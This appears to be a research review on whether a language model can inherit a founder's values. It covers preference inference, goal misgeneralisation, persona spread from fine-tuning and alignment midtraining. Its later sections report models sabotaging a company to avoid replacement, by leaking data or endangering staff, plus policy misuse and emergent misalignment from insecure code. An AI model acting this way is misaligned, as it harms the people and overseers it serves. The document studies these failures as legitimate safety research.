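Now suppose the archive also shows that the founder once closed a foundry whose workers had skills the company would never need again. A loyal founder would refuse to lay them off with probability 0.9, and a cost-counting one with probability 0.1. If the founder kept the workers, the odds move to nine to one in favour of loyalty, and if not, to nine to one against. This one decision is stronger evidence of the founder's goals than any number of decisions made in ordinary recessions.

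The calculation changes if the motives predict slightly different behaviour in recessions. If a cost-counting founder would refuse with probability 0.85, ten refusals give odds of about 1.8 to one in favour of loyalty, and it would take 39 refusals to reach nine to one. The foundry decision can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If there is an even chance that an unrecorded promise to the union would have made a cost-counting founder as likely to refuse as a loyal one, the cost-counting founder's probability of refusing rises to 0.5, and the odds fall from nine to one to 1.8 to one.

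Most founders presumably care about both profit and jobs to some degree, so the board wants to know how much money the founder would have given up to protect a job. It can't learn this from decisions that served both aims, but a decision that made him choose between them sets a limit on the amount. For example, if he spent two million to keep workers the company had no use for, their jobs were worth at least that much to him, provided he knew the cost and knew the workers weren't needed.

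### Goals or mistakes?

The same decision can fit different goals, depending on how well the leader judged the risks. Suppose a founder refused to lay off workers during a recession and nearly bankrupted the company. The founder could have cared more about the workers than about the company's survival, or could have badly wanted the company to survive and misjudged the danger. A model built on the first reading would take the same risk again, while one built on the second would avoid it.

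Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour rules out no goals without assumptions about how the person turns goals into decisions. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy, $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce $\pi$ regardless. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more decisions would not help.

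The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. On that measure, some absurd explanations do extremely well:

- The person cares about nothing and simply follows $\pi$.
- The person wants only to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and always does what they most want.
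- The person wants only to avoid what $\pi$ prescribes, and always does what they least want.

A program for any of these explanations needs little more than a description of $\pi$. None can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify how strong each of the person's biases is and when it operates.

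Choosing the simplest explanation of a leader's decisions can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. If you take a sensible explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. The explanation that a founder wanted to protect the workers is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the founder wanted to ruin them and got every decision backwards.

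The proof depends on using a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how complicated human biases are. Even if it is wrong, the problem of opposite goals remains. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. A builder would have to put such assumptions into the model, and in doing so would decide which of the founder's choices counted as mistakes.

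Saul Kripke raised an older form of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum they have done fits both rules. Kripke argues that their disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which rule they meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and the disposition alone doesn't show which answers are mistaken. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the founder had definite goals, and the question is whether an observer can find them. Kripke's sceptic doubts that any fact about a person settles which rule they were following. The solution Kripke finds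 in Wittgenstein relies on a community whose members agree about how to apply a rule and correct those who differ. Many philosophers reject the solution, the interpretation of Wittgenstein, or both. If the solution is right, whether a model is continuing the founder's rule depends partly on what the people who shared the founder's practice would accept.

### What could narrow the possibilities

The simplest reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to assume something about how people err. The most common assumption is that they choose better options more often, but not always:

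$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better option. On this assumption, inconsistent choices show how strong a preference is. If a founder refuses layoffs nine times out of ten, the expected reward from refusing is higher by $\ln 9 / \beta$, or about $2.2/\beta$. If the founder always refuses, we can tell that the preference is strong, but not how strong.

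Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong this assumption can be before it misleads the observer. The observer can be mistaken about $\beta$ and still recover the person's full ranking of policies, but any other mistake can make the ranking wrong. To recover only the best policy, it is enough that the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Systematic errors violate even this weaker condition. If an overconfident founder keeps buying companies that lose money, an observer using this method will conclude that the founder liked buying companies. A record of decisions doesn't show which ones were mistakes. Psychologists can describe common errors, and founders sometimes admit to particular ones, but both kinds of evidence come from outside the decisions.

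Another reply is to watch the same person in different environments. Amin and Singh let the observer set these up, as a psychologist might put a mouse in a series of mazes. If the observer can choose the consequences of every action, and the subject always acts optimally, a small number of experiments reveals the reward function up to a choice of units. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a similar result for someone who chooses noisily, as in the formula above. With 20 situations and two actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The person's policy gives only 20 independent numbers, since the two probabilities in each situation must add up to one. That leaves one number per situation undetermined. Observing the person in a second environment, where actions have sufficiently different effects, can determine the reward function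 except for a constant added to every reward, which affects no decision.

Some leaders' careers contain this kind of variety. A founder may have run factories in two countries with different labour laws, or led the company both before and after a new technology arrived. But Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how likely the person is to take each action in every situation in both environments. A career may offer only one or two decisions of each kind, and a founder who has died can't make more. They also note that when the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policy can cause large errors in the reward function. The founder's goals must also stay the same throughout, which is doubtful over forty years in business. And both results rely on an assumption about how the person errs, so variety does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection.

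The remaining source of help is the person's own testimony. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) shows how words and behaviour can clarify each other. In its example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug around a laptop and says "Stay away". The movement doesn't show whether the person cares about the laptop, the human nearby or the shape of the path, and the person doesn't say what to stay away from. A language model compares the movement with the shortest route and infers that the person meant the laptop. It then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, and training penalises the reward function if its output changes when the irrelevant numbers do. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that also used language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

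Leaders' records contain many statements about their motives, but a statement helps identify a leader's goals only when founders with different motives would have said different things. Calling the workforce a family is weak evidence because founders with very different motives might say it. A private letter telling the bank that new machinists would cost more to train than the old ones cost to keep would be much better evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one classic experiment, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A founder's account of past mistakes may therefore depend on who asked and when. Developers can also train a language model directly on a leader's stated reasons, but the effect of doing so is a separate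 question for experiment.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Even if a board recovered the founder's goals and wrote them down as a reward function, it would still have to train a model to pursue them. That training can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the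 level.

The researchers had rewarded the right thing in every level. But running to the end earned as much as going for the coin, just as either motive would have led the founder to refuse layoffs in all ten recessions. The agent seems to have learned whichever goal was easier. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. These remedies still require many examples. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and 2% of that is 2,000. In the same paper, another agent learned to go for the coin without any such levels in its initial training. It kept learning in the changed levels without being told when it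 had earned a reward.

CoinRun is an old experiment with a small network trained only on that game, and later research better explains when the failure occurs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the right and wrong goals call for different actions. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, then it can stop at that agent. In the paper's tests, a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the training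 mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better by having a second program pick out the situations where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. The mouse then learned to find the cheese even when only 1% of the mazes had it elsewhere. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than standard training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong. The method also requires a correct reward in the situations the second program picks out. A builder could easily invent a recession in an automated factory, but to score the model's answer, the builder would have to know what the founder wanted in that situation.

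If reviewers score the answers instead, their approval creates a similar ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers training an AI system to answer questions about things its trainers can't observe. It proves that no training method based only on feedback about the system's behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may have learned to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. Nobody can observe what a dead founder would have wanted in a new situation either. A model trained on former colleagues' approval could learn to predict what they would find convincing, rather than what the founder would have wanted, and its answers would only differ where the colleagues were wrong about the founder. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen in practice.

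What a system learned earlier can matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Most learned to seek one object in a first stage of training and a different one in a second, such as a black diamond and then a red cross. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They gave each object a single score, and these scores predicted which object an agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape tended to affect choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they learned much less about what was new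 in the second goal.

A language model fine-tuned on a founder's decisions is also trained in stages, first on other people's writing and then on the decisions. Results from mazes may not carry over to language models. But if the same pattern held, decisions that fit the model's existing preferences would mostly strengthen those preferences, and the model would learn little about what was distinctive in the founder's.

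## When a language model is trained on a few decisions, which wider values does it take on?

The agents in the maze and coin experiments learned only from their own small environments. A language model learns from text about millions of people before it is trained on a founder's decisions, so even a few decisions can suggest what kind of person made them. The model may then answer unrelated questions as that kind of person would. This could help a builder, because no founder leaves enough decisions to cover every situation. But the model could also end up with values the founder never held.

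Language models learn to simulate characters by learning to predict the next words of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. Researchers call a simulated character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona, because their character and the situation together predict how they behave.

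Marks and colleagues argue that a model first learns to simulate a wide range of personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. They predict the effect of a new training example by asking what sort of character would give the answer it contains, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it can explain a result that surprised many researchers in early 2025.

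Researchers fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, and the models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect. Insecure code apparently caused harm only when it suggested something bad about its author. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in a single field made the pattern more active. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. When the researchers strengthened the pattern directly, a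 model without this fine-tuning also misbehaved. Training on just 120 examples of secure code was enough to restore a model that had learned to write insecure code.

### Ninety harmless facts

The "Weird Generalization" experiments, which Betley, Cocola and colleagues published in December 2025, showed that more than bad behaviour can spread this way. The researchers mainly used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and repeated some of the experiments on open models. In one experiment, they wrote 90 questions and answers containing facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and none was unique to him. After being fine-tuned on them, the model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on subjects the facts did not cover.

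Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026) reran this training on GPT-4.1 and measured how often the model identified itself as Hitler. It did so 71% of the time after two passes through the facts and 99% of the time after five.

Betley and colleagues also ran a version that works as a control. They put the biographical examples in a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary helpful answers, which made up 97% of the data. The trained model behaved like Hitler when a question used that format and normally when it did not. Since the same model behaved both ways, fine-tuning in general can't explain the change.

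Their other datasets contained even less information about a person. A model fine-tuned on 208 examples of bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century said the United States had 38 states and described the telegraph as a recent invention. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, also gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Betley and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be the training examples and $c$ a character that might have produced them. Then

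$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(D \mid c)\,P(c).$$

A modern assistant would rarely give only archaic bird names, so $P(D \mid c)$ is tiny for that character. It is high for a person from the 19th century and equally high for someone who is modern except when naming birds, so the examples can't distinguish between these two. They differ in $P(c)$, how plausible each character was before training on the examples. The model had already been trained on a great deal of writing by 19th-century authors and probably on none by anyone who sounds Victorian only when naming birds, so it takes on the broad character. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation after the fact and do not claim they can predict the effect of a new dataset.

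### From economics to crime and taste

A leader's record is more likely to contain opinions on business than facts about birds. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested how far training a model on such opinions affects its answers on other subjects. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then tested all the copies on about 500 prompts on many other subjects. A second model scored each answer's political lean from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left.

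Training on right-leaning economics moved the average score on other subjects by −0.186, and training on left-leaning economics moved it by +0.168. Each model shifted on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, none of which the training data covered. The models shifted less on everyday subjects such as holiday plans and food, and hardly at all on questions chosen to have no political meaning, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Training on balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, presumably because GPT-4.1 started out to the left of them. A builder therefore can't assume that moderate examples will leave a model's other views unchanged.

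The effect persisted when the training data looked more like a company's files. With just 62 practical questions on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, the shifts were still −0.135 and +0.131. Fifty pieces of workplace advice, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, shifted the model by +0.152.

Other checks gave smaller effects. On Gemma-3, an open model from Google, the same economics data produced shifts of −0.04 and +0.09. On an independent set of opinion-poll questions, a score for partisan lean went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data removed about half of the leftward shift and most of the rightward one. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the model, the test and the other training data.

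The effect also appears to weaken on topics further from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports fine-tuning models on liberal and conservative conversations, then testing them with questions about politics, questions about general outlook and a task that measured gender bias. The ideological shift was smaller on questions less related to the training conversations, though it still affected the gender-bias task. This is compatible with the results of Graham and colleagues, whose largest shifts were on ideological subjects. It suggests that a founder's model would mix the founder's values with the original assistant's, to a degree that depends on the topic. If the model were fine-tuned on decisions about staff, its view on pensions might resemble the founder's, or at least that of a similar employer, while its view on customer privacy remained mostly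 that of the original assistant.

The same study trained a second group of models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical treatment. The models' attitudes on those subjects changed, but their behaviour on related tasks did not. A company history that describes the founder's outlook may therefore affect a model's choices less than conversations in which the model itself expresses that outlook.

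Training a model on a few preferences does not always give it the wider values its builder expects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models answered nine political questions differently from the original model, but their answers mostly shifted in similar ways and without a clear political lean. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. The examples contained only the name of a team, which may give too little information about a person.

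### Can a builder control the spread?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity in how traits spread. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one field, then measured how often the same trait appeared in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the trait's frequency in the training field and $p_{\text{out}}$ its frequency in another, the results fell close to a line:

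$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On a made-up line with $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that shows the trait in 50% of answers in the training field shows it in 16% of answers elsewhere. If it shows the trait in 84% of answers in the training field, the figure elsewhere is 31%, and at 98% it is about 50%.

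Training for longer or at a different speed mostly moved a model along the line, so a builder could not use these settings alone to teach the trait thoroughly in one field and keep it out of the others. Updating only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference to flattery. Someone building a model of a founder may want a trait to spread, so that a careful attitude to debt extends to other risks. The experiments do not show whether caution or loyalty would follow the same kind of line.

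The instruction that accompanies the training examples may also matter. A builder would probably tell the model to answer as the founder, a persona far from its usual one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests that this distance could keep what the model learns confined to that persona. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a special instruction much as it normally would, then taught it a new behaviour under that instruction. The behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first step in all nine conditions tested. If the founder persona sounds very unlike the assistant, the founder's values might therefore have less effect when someone consults the model without the instruction.

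### Speaking as someone and holding to their views

A model can adopt a persona convincingly and still drop the persona's beliefs under slight pressure. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to speak as ten historical figures and five typical characters of past eras. They trained each version on 300 answers written in character. When asked about their name, birthplace and work, the models answered as the right person 98.4% of the time.

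The researchers then had each model assert something its character would have believed but that we now know to be false. For Darwin, one such claim was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. When the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the models stood by the false claims 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims. The models often backed down while still speaking in character.

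A more intensive method, which starts with a written description of the character's voice and worldview, raised the figure for false claims to about 62%. Whether a leader's own explanations could have a similar effect is a separate question. Emergent misalignment also went deeper than ordinary role-play. In a test using a different set of statements, a model trained on bad medical advice defended 56% of the false claims attributed to it.

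These tests concerned facts, and a model trained on modern physics has seen strong evidence against the aether. Values may work differently, since no textbook settles how much a company owes its staff. But the assistant's own training also gives it values it can revert to, and a habit of agreeing with the user. If a founder once opposed the whole board over a factory closure, a model might repeat that position in the founder's voice, then abandon it as soon as a director objected. The board could mistake this for the founder changing their mind.

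### The leader and the leader's type

A model needs additional values to extend a leader's decisions to new subjects. If those values come from other people who made similar decisions, the model acquires values typical of people like the leader. This may work quite well for a leader who was typical in most respects, because a person's group can reveal a lot about them. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that language models could predict most votes of individual members, and that the best predictor was a member's national party.

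A founder might write 200 memos in favour of low taxes, free trade and light regulation, but also fish in the local river all his life and campaign for strict laws against polluting it. Training a model on the memos would probably make its answers more hostile to environmental rules, as economics training did with GPT-4.1. Its answers on this subject would then be further from the founder's views than they were before the training.

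More memos would not help, for the same reason that more refusals of layoffs could not separate loyalty from thrift. Suppose that, based on everything the model has read, a businessman with these economic views is 20 times as likely to oppose environmental rules as to support them. The memos leave those odds at 20 to 1 because a supporter and an opponent are equally likely to write them. Now suppose a supporter would write a letter backing the river law with probability 0.9, and an opponent with probability 0.05. One such letter would cut the odds to about 1.1 to 1. A second, independent letter would make them about 16 to 1 in favour of the businessman being a supporter.

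Fine-tuning is only roughly like this calculation, and two letters among 200 memos might have little effect. The model could also learn the wrong lesson from them, perhaps that the founder cared about fish. In the bird experiment, the model took on a different character from the one with a single odd exception because that one was so implausible. A real leader may well have several odd exceptions, and the tendency that lets a model generalise from a few decisions would then make it leave them out.

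Graham and colleagues saw signs that the characters were more specific than "left" or "right". A model trained to praise classical music in the tone of a snobbish professor gave right-leaning answers about race and transgender people but left-leaning ones about the environment. This is encouraging because it means a model need not reduce everyone to a party label. But a snobbish professor is still a stock character, and the researchers do not yet know what mechanism produces these characters.

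Models also tend to exaggerate how much a type determines. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people. They then calculated the share of the variation in answers that depended on a person's group:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}.$$

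Political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% among Americans simulated by language models. For confidence in banks, they accounted for about 1.5% among real Americans and up to 67% among simulated ones. The larger models exaggerated the link between political views and these attitudes at least as much as the smallest model did.

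*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) found that models also portray specialists in the same field of philosophy as holding very similar views, when they often disagree. Models could make the same mistake about chief executives in one industry. An earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), found that models were 9.7% harder to steer towards people whose opinions did not fit their group.

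A leader's archive contains far more than a demographic profile, so a model trained on the archive should rely less on stereotypes, though how much less is uncertain. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning, like prompting, failed to reproduce how real people's attitudes relate to one another. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that even models built from extensive information about one person were only slightly more accurate than a generic persona.

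### Famous and obscure leaders

A famous leader's persona is much easier to call up because the leader is already a character in the model's training text. Berczi and colleagues put the facts about Hitler into a prompt, without any fine-tuning, and Llama 3.3 70B began to switch to his persona after about six facts. Facts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt also worked, though less completely. Prompts with up to 90 archaic bird names, German city names or Israeli dishes produced essentially no shift, although fine-tuning on similar data had worked. The researchers conclude that prompting alone works only with a coherent character that the model has already learned well.

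Betley and colleagues found an even clearer case of a model relying on its earlier training. They trained GPT-4.1 to act as various American presidents when given strings of digits containing each president's number. In some runs, the model then responded correctly to the numbers of presidents they had left out of this training. Everything it expressed about those presidents must have come from its earlier training.

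For someone as well documented as Matsushita, a model may therefore have learned about unusual views that a small archive would leave out. But it has learned about the public figure, whom admirers, critics and journalists have described for decades. If private papers show that he acted differently, the model has to give a few documents more weight than a large published record. A result from Berczi and colleagues suggests this could be hard. They took the models fine-tuned on Hitler's biography and gave them prompts containing facts that contradicted the persona. This undid 68% of the harm to the models' answers after two passes of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. A reputation learned from thousands of documents might be at least as hard to correct, though they did not test that.

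Fame also makes the model harder to check. A builder can withhold a famous decision from fine-tuning, but the pretraining data may already describe it. If the model gets the decision right, it may have memorized the outcome.

A model has learned little about an obscure founder, so it relies more on what it has learned about similar people. The machine-tool founder's decisions fit both loyalty and thrift, but the model may still lean towards one motive because its training text describes other employers who never laid anyone off. If most of those stories are about loyalty, the model will tend to attribute loyalty to this founder too. It would then recommend keeping the staff after automation because of a motive it learned from stories about other employers.

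People who worked with the founder could look for this problem by asking the model about subjects on which the founder used to surprise them. They could start before training, because Graham and colleagues found that putting five of the training examples in a prompt often showed which way fine-tuning would shift a model's other views. The preview missed some shifts, so they would need to ask the same questions again after training.

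## Does it help to teach the model the leader's reasons?

The machine-tool founder's ten refusals to lay anyone off could reflect either loyalty or thrift, and a model trained on them alone may learn whichever motive its earlier training makes more likely. A builder could try to prevent this by teaching the model the founder's reasons too. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that reasons can change what a model learns from the same examples, at least when researchers write the reasons themselves. With a real leader, the builder also has to ask whether the reasons in the archive are the ones the leader acted on.

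### Explanations before demonstrations

Some AI companies write a document describing how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. They usually teach it through demonstrations, which here are conversations in which the assistant behaves as the document asks. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between the original training on general text and the fine-tuning on demonstrations:

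1. Write a spec that sets out the intended behaviour and the values behind it.
2. Generate a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the model to predict the text of these documents, just as it learned from ordinary text.
4. Fine-tune it on demonstrations of the intended behaviour.

Li and colleagues reasoned that demonstrations often fit several values, as the founder's refusals do. If the model already knows what the behaviour is for, it may learn the intended value from the demonstrations rather than another that fits equally well.

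They tried this with conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. An assistant with these tastes might value things that are affordable and easy to find, might favour American culture, or might just like those cheeses. They wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on documents about affordability and another copy on documents about America. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

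The affordability copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, which the conversations didn't cover. The other copy gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural policy. Since the fine-tuning data was identical, the difference must have come from the explanations.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the documents alone had produced this result. Models that received the documents and general training as an assistant, but no cheese conversations, showed the intended values less often in new areas than models that received both the documents and the conversations.

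Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and measured the joint effect more strictly. Let $T(E, D)$ be a model's score for the value, where $E$ is 1 if it received the explanations and 0 if not, and $D$ is the same for the demonstrations. They calculated

$$T(1,1) - T(0,1) - T(1,0) + T(0,0).$$

The joint effect is positive when explanations raise the score more for a model that also gets the demonstrations. For example, if explanations raise the score from 0.30 to 0.40 without demonstrations and from 0.35 to 0.60 with them, the joint effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

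Of the twelve results, covering six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were compatible with zero. On Llama, the joint effect was 0.16 for pro-American values but slightly negative for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to recreate parts of the method and trained each version only once, so some of this variation may be noise. But a builder can't count on a model to interpret decisions in light of an explanation, because sometimes it just picks up the opinions in the documents.

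### A harder test

Li and colleagues' larger test was for agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this, for instance by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this test explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training demonstrations were very different from the test, because they were short conversations in which the model used no tools and had nothing at stake.

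| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then those demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations in the second row show the assistant reasoning about the spec before answering, so this version also received some explanation. Adding the documents still helped, especially on Qwen2.5. Baines and colleagues tested the models the researchers had released and found rates of about 3% and 11% for the full method, close to the original results.

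The documents also cut the number of demonstrations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. The smallest set that Li and colleagues tried had 1,250 examples, so this benefit is untested for a builder with only a few hundred of a leader's decisions. With the largest sets, of up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, provided the demonstrations included reasoning. Both versions then took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer reveal a difference. The researchers caution that the benefit may disappear with very large amounts of reasoning training.

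Builders can also put the reasons into the demonstrations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down an unethical opportunity. The examples closely resembled the test, but harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the assistant's ethics and values, it fell to about 3%. The assistant refused in both sets, so the further drop seems to have come from the reasoning.

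They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised a user who faced a dilemma. Giving advice is closer to the job of a founder's model, which advises a board and does not act for itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%.

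### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

A founder who leaves behind a rule such as "never lay anyone off" could state it alone, explain its purpose, or add detailed instructions for particular cases. Li and colleagues compared three specs that differed in this way but shared five core rules. The first had only those rules. The second also gave the values and motives behind each rule, and the third instead added many narrower rules, making it about as long as the second.

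Explanations and narrower rules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations were better than narrower rules at preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with narrower rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. However, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught one model the same rules either bare, as rules its constitution assigned, or as consequences of a value. They found little difference between the three versions, with one training run for each.

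The evidence for explanations over detailed rules is therefore fairly thin, but a founder has another reason to prefer explanations, which is that detailed rules cover only the cases somebody thought of. A founder who wrote in 1985 that "we keep people through a slump because we will need their skills when orders return" never mentioned automation, but a reader can tell that this reason no longer applies in a factory where machines have replaced those skills. A reader couldn't learn that from a longer list of rules about notice periods and short-time working.

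### Does later training erase the lesson?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a more discouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Afterwards, they still differed slightly on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On most tests based on conversations, the first two copies scored about the same, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three were indistinguishable on average.

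This result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues because the set-ups were different. OpenAI's documents portrayed fictional AIs choosing between good and bad actions and gave reasons for those choices, but did not systematically explain a set of values for the model being trained to hold. The researchers also left out later demonstrations of good behaviour to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues followed their explanations with demonstrations of the same values, and found that the explanations worked much less well alone.

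The content of later training probably matters too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of documents teaching a value disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. If a company taught a model its founder's values and then trained it further on ordinary office work, the model might lose some of those values without the company noticing.

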